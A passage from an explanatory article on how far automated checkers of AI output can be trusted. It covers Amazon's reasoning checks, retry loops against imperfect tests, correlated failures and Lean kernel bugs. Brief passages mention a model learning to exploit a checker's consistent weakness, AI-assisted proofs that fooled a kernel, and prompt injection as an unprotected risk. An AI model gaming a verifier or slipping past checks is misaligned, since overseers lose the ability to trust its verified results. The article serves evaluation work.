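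Bayless and colleagues had two of the other checkers judge whether the final answers were right. The soundness of Amazon's checker on the revised answers was 89.9% according to the panel and 93.9% according to the span-by-span FACTS judge. Since the paper divides false acceptances by all answers, and Amazon's checker accepted 23.6% of them, the panel must have rejected 43% of the accepted answers (10.1 of the 23.6 percentage points). The FACTS judge rejected 26% of the accepted answers.

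These figures can't be compared directly with the 99.4%, which was measured against known labels, because they rely on judges that make many mistakes. In the main test, the panel rejected 68% of right answers and the FACTS judge rejected 29%. If all 123 accepted answers had been right, judges with those error rates would have rejected more of them than they did, so correcting for the judges' errors gives a negative share of wrong answers in both cases.

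The judges probably found these 123 answers easier to approve than the average right answer, so their usual error rates don't apply and their verdicts don't establish whether soundness fell. The paper gives the judges' figures only for the final answers, so there is no earlier value to compare them with. People could settle the question by labeling the 123 answers.

In a separate experiment on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the formal rules, acceptances rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Within five rounds, the checker accepted revised versions of 83% of the answers it had first called "invalid" and 69% of those it had called "satisfiable", but none that it had called "impossible". Much of this may be real improvement, because the solver's feedback to the model identifies which rules an answer breaks or which condition is missing. But the figures count the checker's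 own acceptances, not correct answers.

An accepted revision can also be true and still mislead. The senior with $35.40 can get into the park by buying credit, and the checker returned "satisfiable" for the chatbot's "No". The chatbot could revise its answer to "If you don't buy credit, $35.40 is not enough". That follows from the rules, so the checker could correctly call it valid, but the senior might still go home.

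### Resampling against imperfect tests

Programmers can check a program with little effort using unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. By 2024, some researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by generating programs until one passed. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct.

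For several weak models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Retrying can't bring these models up to GPT-4o's accuracy, because it produces more accepted programs without making each one more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that was accepted a penalty. With a penalty of 4, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. At that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Models solved the easy exercises early, so later acceptances came mostly from hard ones, where wrong programs were more common. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, the share of wrong acceptances rose much more slowly with further attempts, and the researchers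 couldn't explain why.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since measured the same trend in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted its solution, and asked experts to review a sample of the accepted solutions.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to experts | Wrong according to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B |
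|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Nearly half of the solutions accepted after five to eight attempts were wrong. The results from the two language models in the last columns show the same trend, but one model flagged roughly half as many errors as the experts and the other roughly a quarter as many. A company that relied on such a model to audit its retry loop would therefore underestimate how many wrong solutions the loop accepts.

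A short calculation explains the trend. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, and that one attempt in N passes on a particular problem. From the formulas in Rao and colleagues, the share of those acceptances that are wrong is f(N − 1)/(1 − f). If f is 1.8%, this share is 1.8% when one attempt in two passes, 16.5% when one in ten does and 90% when one in 50 does. When passes are that rare, the checker's mistakes account for nearly all of them. An acceptance on the fiftieth attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than one on the second.

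Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weak models are more often wrong. Iyengar examined 17 models on HumanEval and found that the tests accept a larger share of strong models' wrong programs, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings are compatible because the first is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. Suppose a strong model gets 90 programs in 100 right, and the tests accept all 90 and 31% of the other 10. About 3% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model gets 10 in 100 right, and the tests accept all 10 and 1.5% of the other 90, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

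The strong model is still the better choice for a first attempt, but retries are riskier on the problems it can't solve. If attempts are independent and the checker accepts 31% of wrong programs, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten wrong programs will pass, compared with 14% if it accepts 1.5%. A company that upgrades its generator should measure the checker's false-acceptance rate again before keeping the old retry limit.

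A checker also needs to be stricter when more retries are allowed. Iyengar found this with a language model that judged repairs to real software. With only one attempt, filtering at a moderate threshold lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and the repair system could not try again. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

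However, adding more tests of the same kind may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined choices among 64 candidate programs when the task contained a false premise and the checker wrote its own tests. Going from 5 tests to the largest number tried left the rate of avoidable wrong choices unchanged on one set of exercises and lowered it by 2.6 percentage points on another. The paper attributes this to tests that contain the same error as the programs, in which case more of these tests would repeat the error.

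### Training on accepted answers

Developers also use accepted answers to train the next version of a model, so a false acceptance can teach it the mistake. Rao and colleagues tested a common method that trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With two attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B produced 5,246 pairs and scored an average of 21.7 on five math benchmarks after training. With 16 attempts, it produced 16,241 pairs but scored lower, at 20.7.

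The extra pairs came from problems on which the model seldom passed, where false acceptances are most common. Rao and colleagues give a second reason: learning from a very rare answer requires a larger change to the model, which can make training unstable. Three times as much data clearly didn't help, although the drop is only one point and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Random mistakes seem to do less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped some of the pass and fail results during training. The best score on unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50% the verdict is random, so much of that last score probably reflects what the model could do before training. Each setting used a single random seed, so small differences are unreliable.

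These results don't carry over to a checker with a consistent weakness, such as always passing a certain style of wrong answer, because a model can learn to exploit it in a way that isn't possible with random flips.

### Learning a checker inside the loop

*Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan and colleagues, proves limits on mistakes that hold for reasoning traces in any order. The limits therefore also hold when a language model chooses each new trace in response to the last rejection.

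With |H| candidate checkers, the limit on mistakes grows with log |H| if both kinds of mistake count equally, but it can reach |H| − 1 if the learner may never accept a faulty step. Allowing a few soundness mistakes gives limits in between. At each step, the learner compares how hard its remaining task would be if it wrongly accepted, which uses up one of the allowed mistakes, with how hard it would be if it wrongly rejected. Once none are left, it accepts a step only if every remaining candidate does. In another version, a developer assigns a weight to each kind of mistake, and the learner minimizes the weighted total.

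With a good checker, retries can make a weak generator much more reliable. Suppose a generator has a 30% chance of producing a right next step whenever the steps so far are right. Its chance of completing a ten-step solution without retries is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If a perfect checker examines each step and the generator gets up to 20 tries per step, it completes the whole solution about 99% of the time. Several weak generators, such as one good at calculus and another good at geometry, can also work together, as long as at least one of them has a reasonable chance at each step.

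For a learned checker, the procedure has two stages:

1. The generator and checker work through a sample of problems together. An expert reviews the completed solutions and the failed searches, and the learner updates the checker when it finds a mistake. Because the number of mistakes has a limit, so does the number of versions of the checker.
2. The learner tests these versions on a second sample of problems and keeps one that does well.

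In use, the system outputs either a solution or "I don't know". The probability that it outputs a faulty solution is at most ε_s, a small number that depends on the limit on soundness mistakes. If the checker never accepts a faulty step, ε_s is zero. Wrongly rejecting good steps mainly makes the system say "I don't know" more often. ε_s already accounts for retries because it bounds the probability of a faulty output over the whole exchange on a new problem, whereas a false-acceptance rate for single answers does not.

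The result depends on training the checker on exchanges that include its own mistakes. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a generator that behaves well until the checker wrongly rejects a good step, and then often proposes one particular bad step. A perfect checker never wrongly rejects a step, so the bad step almost never appears in training data from exchanges with one. A checker trained on such data must either reject many unfamiliar steps, most of them good, or risk accepting the bad one. In this example, training on exchanges that include the checker's own mistakes instead lowers the rate of soundness errors by a factor roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the class of checkers.

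The guarantee still assumes that one of the candidate checkers is perfect and that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. It also requires an expert during training, unless each problem has so few right solutions that a complete list of them can replace the expert. A refund question can have too many acceptable answers to list, so an airline would need staff to review the rewritten answers as well as the originals.

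## Combining several checkers or many checked steps

A long argument is right only if every step is right. If a system requires several checkers to agree, a wrong answer gets through only if all of them accept it. In both cases, the percentages can be multiplied if the errors are independent. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each of three checkers accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance that all three accept a particular wrong answer is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

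Both calculations assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of another. The table compares independence with two extremes.

| How the failures fall | All 100 steps are right | All three checkers accept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | 0.0125% |
| Always on the same cases | 99% | 5% |
| Never on the same case | 0% | 0% |

When failures overlap, a chain of steps does better because fewer cases contain a failure, but a panel of checkers does worse because the extra checkers miss the same wrong answers as the original one. From the individual percentages alone, a reader can conclude only that the chain succeeds between 0% and 99% of the time and that the panel fails between 0% and 5% of the time.

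### Meyer's argument for proof

Precision, the share of approvals that are right, is the rate to multiply across a chain of approved steps. Suppose a checker approves all ten claims in a chatbot's reply, and its precision is 94.4%, as in Amazon's strictest setting. If the errors are independent, all ten claims are right about 56% of the time. Using the measured soundness of 99.4% instead would give 94%, which is far too high because measured soundness counts every rejection as a success.

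In *AI for software engineering* (2025), Bertrand Meyer uses this kind of compounding to argue that AI-written software needs proof. He takes the calculation from Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). If a system has N modules, each with probability p of being correct, the system is correct with probability p^N, "assuming independence". If p is 99.9%, a system of 1,000 modules has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 modules has less than a 1% chance.

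Meyer accepts that a tool that is usually right can be very useful in translation or medical imaging, where human experts also make mistakes. He thinks professional software is different because developers can't ship it until they have fixed all the critical bugs. He exempts casual programs, such as a demo for investors, whose developers can avoid the inputs that make it crash. For all other software, he argues, a language model produces only probably correct answers, and multiplying their probabilities can't come close to guaranteeing that a realistic system is correct.

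Meyer's remedy is to have AI propose both the code and a formal specification, a little at a time, while a proof tool checks the code against the specification. A successful proof covers every input, so there is no percentage to compound. Meyer adds that this certainty holds only "within the limits of the theory and the tools", and that writing a formal specification is as hard as writing the program.

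In a published reply, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez agrees that language models should work with formal proof but rejects three of Meyer's premises:

- Failures in real systems are not independent, so p^N is the wrong formula.
- Correctness on every input differs from reliability over a distribution of inputs. A program can be "almost correct" in the second sense, and most business software is.
- Hallucination isn't an unavoidable feature of AI output. If a system releases only what a verifier accepts, its hallucination rate is zero relative to the verifier's logic.

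Sepulveda-Jimenez cites a well-known 1986 experiment for the claim about independence. The experiment also illustrates the difference between correctness and reliability.

### Programs written separately

The experiment tested N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then rarely fail on the same input.

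Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing the project with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

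The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistake in a condition that required the program to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers handled only one of the two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 inputs that the second got wrong. Using programmers from two universities didn't help, since every shared fault the researchers had analyzed so far appeared in programs from both.

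The experiment supports Sepulveda-Jimenez's distinction between correctness and reliability. At least 21 of the 27 programs were incorrect, since each failed on some input, but most of those 21 failed less than once in a thousand tests. Dijkstra's p is the chance that a module contains no error, so a system with only a 37% chance of being free of errors might still work nearly all the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the system's use, since a failure rate of one in a thousand might be acceptable for booking but not for missile defense.

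Knight and Leveson's result is weaker evidence against p^N, because they compared versions of one program, whereas Dijkstra's formula concerns different modules that must all work. If faults cluster in the same systems, the chance that every module is correct is higher than p^N. But without independence, if each of 1,000 modules has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that they all are could be anywhere from 0% to 99.9%. Meyer's 37% is therefore not a reliable prediction, but his conclusion that high percentages for the parts can't guarantee the whole still holds.

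The point about hallucination is true of the formulas that a verifier checks, but a refund policy in English still has to be translated into those formulas. Sepulveda-Jimenez identifies a related open problem, which is that the specification and the program may both be written by language models that make similar mistakes. If both contain the same misreading of the request, the proof will succeed and the program will be wrong.

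Recent experiments show that language models do make similar mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

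Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, but a majority vote among three failed on 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. Voting would have helped far more if failures had been independent, because the average trio would then have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

The two research teams disagree about the cause of the shared failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of theirs to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had corrected the same specification after an earlier experiment, and they believed none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it. They thought some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone.

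Clear specifications don't remove the problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 contest-style programming problems, chosen partly because each has a precise statement and only one correct behavior. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that figure was less than 30%. Switching models mattered much more than switching programming languages or rewording the prompt.

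### Three translations and three judges

Amazon's checker uses the same idea when it requires three language models to agree on a translation. Bayless and colleagues tested versions with one translation and with three, as well as a single language-model judge and a panel of three. The table compares the measured rates with those expected under independence.

| | One alone | Three agreeing, if independent | Three agreeing, measured |
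|---|---|---|---|
| Translations: wrong answers accepted | 4.8% (27 of 558) | 0.01% | 1.8% (10) |
| Judges: wrong answers accepted | 6.3% (35 of 558) | 0.02% | 5.4% (30) |

Two extra translations eliminated 17 of 27 false acceptances, while two extra judges eliminated only 5 of 35. If the errors had been independent, neither group of three would have been likely to accept even one wrong answer in the whole test. The translations came from different models, which may be why they did better, but the experiment didn't isolate that factor.

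The comparison is rough. Cubing the rate for a single translation assumes that all three models have the same error rate, and the paper doesn't report a rate for each model. The checker also compares the content of the translations instead of counting three separate verdicts, so it can reject an answer as ambiguous even if each translation would have led to "valid" on its own. The counts are also small, and they include three runs of every answer.

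The most important reason is that all the translations use the same formal rules, which no one had corrected for this test. If a rule omits an exception in the policy, three perfect translations of a wrong answer can all lead to "valid", and adding more translations can't fix that.

Even without a shared mistake in the rules, some answers are harder to translate than others. Suppose 90% of wrong answers never pass, while each translation of the other 10% has a 48% chance of letting the answer through. A check using one translation then accepts 4.8% of wrong answers. If the three models err independently on any given answer, all three accept 0.48³, or 11%, of the difficult ones. That is 1.1% of all wrong answers, about a hundred times the rate you get by cubing 4.8%.

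The next table compares Amazon's results with this pattern and with a second one. In the second pattern, 1.8% of wrong answers always pass, and each translation has a 3.1% chance of letting through any other wrong answer.

| | One translation | At least 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by Amazon | 4.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% | – |
| All wrong answers equally difficult | 4.8% | 0.7% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
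| One in ten passes about half the time | 4.8% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 0.006% |
| 1.8% always pass | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Amazon's figures are closest to the last row, where adding more translations would reduce recall without preventing any more false acceptances. The match could be a coincidence, because there were so few false acceptances. But two patterns that look the same with one translation give very different results with ten, so a developer has to test the combination itself.

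*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the effect by how much an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right. This factor equals recall divided by the false-acceptance rate. For a single translation in Amazon's test, it is 5.8. Three independent checkers of that quality would multiply the odds by 5.8 three times, or by about 194, but the measured factor for three agreeing translations was 8.3. For the judges, the factor rose only from 5.6 for one judge to 6.0 for three, so the second and third judges added very little evidence.

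The paper explains that later checks contribute less because the wrong answers that survive one check are mostly of the kinds that such checkers tend to miss, so they are harder for the next checker to catch. This effect is strongest if the checkers share a model family, prompt style or training data with one another and with the model that wrote the answer.

Overlap also helps, because the same right answers tend to pass every check. Recall fell from 28.0% with one translation to 14.9% with three. If the checks had accepted right answers independently, it would have fallen to 2.2%.

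### Proof kernels with different bugs

Mathematicians combine checkers too, by running a proof through a second kernel. They expect each kernel to be logically sound, so the second is there to catch programming mistakes in the first. In 2026 AI made those mistakes much easier to find. In March, people working with AI found seven proofs of falsehood in the proof assistant Rocq. On 22 July Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

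Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture three days later. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

Nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, was the independent checker that also accepted the disproof. Its developers had already fixed the bug that let the disproof through, but the version that accepted it was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

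A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had copied the design of the faulty part. Knight and Leveson measured this kind of shared failure. Nanoda's bug, by contrast, was unrelated to the official kernel's. Two unrelated bugs would almost never affect the same proof by chance, but an attacker who knows about both can write a proof that exploits them together.

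Lawrence Paulson, who originally developed the proof assistant Isabelle, responded on his blog, Machine Logic, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Rechecking requires the system to store the whole proof, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too.

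He also thinks the systems that store proofs are more prone to bugs, because their kernels have to include complicated features that other systems build outside the kernel. He recommends systems with small kernels, such as HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

Two days later, without mentioning Paulson, de Moura defended independent kernels. He argued that the second kernel made cheating harder because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, though users must keep both kernels up to date. He also cited a new search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had run using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The search found several, and nanoda caught all of them. According to later Lean release notes, some of the kernel's bugs affected even the recommended procedure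 for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

These results show that an independent checker can catch a kernel's errors. They don't fully answer Paulson, because Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, and nobody had used those bugs to pass off a false theorem. Paulson's objection about memory also remains. De Moura himself wrote in October that the current way of running external kernels can't handle the largest new proof libraries.

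By then Lean came with a kernel called con-leche, which has a proof of consistency. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. As de Moura notes, the proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code but not in the compiler that turns the code into a running program.

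Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a kernel written in the programming language Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm as con-leche. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept an invalid proof, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

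The two verified kernels aren't entirely independent of each other or of the official Lean kernel they are supposed to check. Con-ron relies on con-leche's consistency proof, so a mistake in that proof could affect both. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and AI systems had found several bugs in that kernel only months earlier. An accidental error in the proof would go unnoticed only if it coincided with a remaining bug in the official kernel.

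### A case where multiplication is valid

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two checkers fail independently. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hardwired and simple enough that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

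It would be wrong to give both systems a failure rate of one in 1,000 and claim one in a million for the pair. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one system makes a failure of the other more likely. For two ordinary systems, the chance that both fail is

p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and θ₁ and θ₂ are each system's chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the difficult demands for one are also difficult for the other. In the earlier example where one wrong answer in ten has a 48% chance of passing, the product for two translations is 0.23% and the covariance is 2.07%, so nearly all the risk comes from the overlap.

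Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking a different question about the simple system. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it always shuts down the reactor when necessary, so the pair can't fail. The pair therefore fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
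2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The chance that the pair fails is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. If we already know A's failure rate, learning that B is imperfect doesn't tell us whether the current demand is one that A gets wrong. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

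This gives

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect (p_B), the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Difficult demands don't matter here because p_B doesn't describe what happens on any particular demand.

The bound assumes that either system is enough on its own and that the two share very little equipment. It also assumes that a "perfect" system is one that always does what it really should. A proof that B meets its specification isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong.

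The argument assumes that p_A and p_B are known, but in practice assessors only have beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 1% and p_B is 20%. If they didn't, p_A is 0.1% and p_B is 1%. The averages are 0.55% and 10.5%, and their product is 0.058%. But the average of the two products is 0.10%, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by almost half.

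Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault that is common to both systems. They assume pessimistically that such a fault makes both fail every time, which gives a total of about

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C in a well-analyzed safety system, in line with limits that British nuclear regulators place on such claims. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a second system that is only "quasi-perfect".

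For a checker of chatbot answers, C could be much larger. Suppose an airline approves a refund answer only if both Amazon's checker and a short program written by its own engineers accept it. The program takes dates and fares from a form, so it doesn't have to translate English. Amazon's checker accepts 1.8% of wrong answers, and the airline is 95% confident that its program is perfect. Multiplying 1.8% by the remaining 5% gives 0.09%. But if there is a 1% chance that the airline misread its own policy and built that mistake into both, the total is 1.09%. The airline would gain more from having a second person read the policy than from improving either checker. Requiring both to accept would also reject more right answers, just as two systems that can each shut down a reactor may cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

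The bound applies to demands that arrive at random, but an attacker chooses theirs. Someone who knows of a bug in Lean's official kernel can submit a proof that exploits it, so for that proof p_A is 100% and the bound is p_B. The protection then depends entirely on confidence that the second kernel is perfect. A consistency proof like con-leche's can raise that confidence in a way that a long record of correct verdicts on ordinary proofs can't.

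## Deciding what to accept, buy or require

Most buyers first learn about a checker from a product announcement, which seldom gives the counts behind its figures. Amazon's announcements for Automated Reasoning checks have changed over time:

- AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), from December of that year, gave no percentage. It described automated reasoning tools as "not guessing or predicting accuracy".
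- AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), from August, advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs".
- AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), from June, repeated the figure and promised "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

None of them names the test behind the 99%. The figure appeared three months before the first version of the paper by Bayless and colleagues, so it may come from a different test.

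"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a checker that reached 99% for one customer and 60% for another would fit the description. "Accuracy" usually means the share of all verdicts that are correct, but "detecting correct responses" sounds more like recall. The table shows what the paper reports for each possible meaning.

| Possible meaning of the 99% | Main test, strictest setting | Ryanair test, corrected rules |
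|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are correct (accuracy) | 42% | 61% |
| Share of right answers accepted (recall) | 14.9% | 45.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right (precision) | 94.4% | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Share of decisions that aren't wrong approvals (measured soundness) | 99.4% | 100% |

In the main test, only measured soundness reaches 99%, and it fits the advertised wording worst, since a checker that rejects everything scores 100%.

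The phrase "rather than probabilistic testing" is also hard to reconcile with a percentage. The solver's deductions have a mathematical guarantee, but a 99% figure for the whole product, including translation, can only come from testing. A buyer should ask Amazon which rate the 99% refers to and which test produced it.

### When it pays to skip review

With the mix of answers in Amazon's main test, 1,000 requests lead to about 100 correct approvals, 6 wrong approvals and 894 answers that go to revision or human review. Suppose a company's staff currently review every answer before a customer sees it, at $4 each, and the company is considering sending approved answers without review.

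Each skipped review saves $4, but 5.6% of the approved answers are wrong. Skipping therefore pays only if

5.6% × (cost of a wrong approval) < $4,

which means a wrong approval must cost less than about $72. A wrong answer about a baggage fee might cost less than that, but a mistaken promise of a $400 refund would cost more.

The same calculation works for rejected answers. About 36% of them are wrong, so reviewing them saves money if a wrong answer costs more than about $11. These two cost thresholds determine the cheapest policy.

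| Cost of a wrong answer | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than $11 | Send out every answer without review |
| $11 to $72 | Review only the answers that the checker rejects |
| More than $72 | Review every answer |

The checker's verdict changes what the company should do only in the middle row. In that row, the checker saves at most about 35 cents per request, before subtracting its own cost. AWS charges for every validation request, whatever the verdict, so each retry adds to the bill. Automatic revision could replace some human reviews, but the company would then need error rates for the revised answers.

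The $72 limit is uncertain because it comes from 10 wrong answers among 179 approvals. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 2.7% to 10%, so the limit could be anywhere from $40 to about $150. The limit also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the checker's error rates stayed the same, the limit would rise to about $640 if only 5% of the chatbot's answers were wrong and fall to about $8 if 90% were.

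Human reviewers also miss wrong answers. If they catch only 80% of them, a review is worth less, and the limit rises from $72 to about $90.

### When to require logical soundness

This calculation treats a wrong approval as an ordinary business expense. In some uses that isn't reasonable, and a buyer should require logical soundness:

- A single mistake could cause harm that money can't repair, such as a fatal dose of a drug.
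- An attacker can search for a wrong input that passes and then use it repeatedly.
- Other results depend on every accepted one, as in a library of mathematical proofs.
- The acceptable failure rate is too low for anyone to demonstrate by testing.

The requirement has to state its scope. Suppose an airline wants to pay refunds automatically. A program could take the fare, the flight's status and the length of the delay from the booking system, and apply formal rules that the airline's policy staff have approved. The airline could then require the following:

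> For every possible combination of these fields, the program pays a refund only if the approved rules allow it. It refers every other case to a person.

A percentage can still describe what share of cases the program handles without help. But if the program ever pays a refund that the rules forbid, it has failed the requirement, however many other refunds it handled correctly. The supplier should also list what the guarantee assumes, such as correct booking data, a correct solver and rules that match the airline's real policy.

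The airline's chatbot could still explain the refund policy in English, with a checker that has only a measured error rate. If the chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the payment program won't pay it, but the airline may owe the customer an apology or compensation.

This approach works only if someone can reduce the task to well-defined inputs and rules. Nobody can do that for a free-text description of a patient's symptoms, so no supplier can offer logical soundness for the advice as a whole. If even rare mistakes are unacceptable, the buyer has to either have a qualified person check every answer or not automate the task.

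### What a complete claim contains

Where a measured rate is good enough, a buyer can ask the supplier to fill in the blanks in a claim like this:

> For [scope], version [version] of the checker [event counted] in [number] of [sample size] cases from [population]. At [confidence level], the rate in that population is at most [bound]. The test allowed [number] attempts per request.

For Amazon's main test, a completed version might read:

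The checker ran three times on each of 563 answers to questions about English policy documents, and it approved a wrong answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions (0.6%). If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.3% to 1.1%. The checker used formal rules that nobody had corrected and required all three translations to agree. Human annotators supplied the right answers, and researchers made most of the wrong ones by altering right ones. The test allowed one attempt per answer.

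This is much longer than "up to 99% accuracy", but a buyer can compare it with the intended use. The supplier should attach all four counts so the buyer can also calculate precision and recall.

The version of the checker needs particular care. AWS lets customers save an unchangeable copy of a tested policy, but the checker also depends on a confidence threshold and on the language models that translate the text. If the supplier can replace those models without notice, the published rate may no longer apply to the product the buyer is using.

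The scope should also list inputs that the checker can't handle. According to AWS's user guide, the checks work only on US English and on complete responses, so they can't check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. If part of a submission is encoded, the system might not evaluate the rest either. The checks also don't protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in the text it reads.

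### An acceptance test on the buyer's own cases

Even a complete claim covers only the supplier's test cases, so a buyer should run a test on its own cases. Suppose a review costs $4 and a wrong approval costs $100. Skipping review then saves money if fewer than 4% of approved answers are wrong. The table gives three tests that would support a rate below 4% at 95% confidence, assuming the cases are independent.

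| Approved answers to label | Wrong ones allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 5.6% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0 | 48% | 1.4% |
| 117 | 1 | 67% | 1.0% |
| 156 | 2 | 79% | 0.7% |

A good checker would fail the smallest test about half the time. The largest test is fairer to the supplier, but a checker with the precision found in Amazon's main test would still almost certainly fail it. If the checker approves 10.6% of answers, the company needs about 1,470 requests to get 156 approvals.

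The company could run the test as follows:

1. Before the test, agree on the pass mark and fix the policy, the confidence threshold, the translation models and the number of retries.
2. Draw a random sample of recent requests that nobody used to write or correct the rules. Run each one through the whole process, including any retries, and count it once.
3. Have two people independently label every approved answer from the original policy, without seeing the checker's explanation. A third person settles disagreements.
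4. Label a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate recall.
5. Separately, try cases that would be rare in a random sample but costly, such as unanswerable questions, answers that omit an exception and text with hidden instructions.

A false acceptance in the fifth step doesn't belong in the overall rate, because the testers chose the cases in that step deliberately. The company should fix the cause or send all requests of that kind to a person.

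The checker also has to approve enough answers to be worth its price. If 1% of approvals are wrong and each wrong one costs $100, skipping a $4 review of an approved answer saves $3 on average. A checker that costs 20 cents per request would then have to approve at least one answer in 15 to break even.

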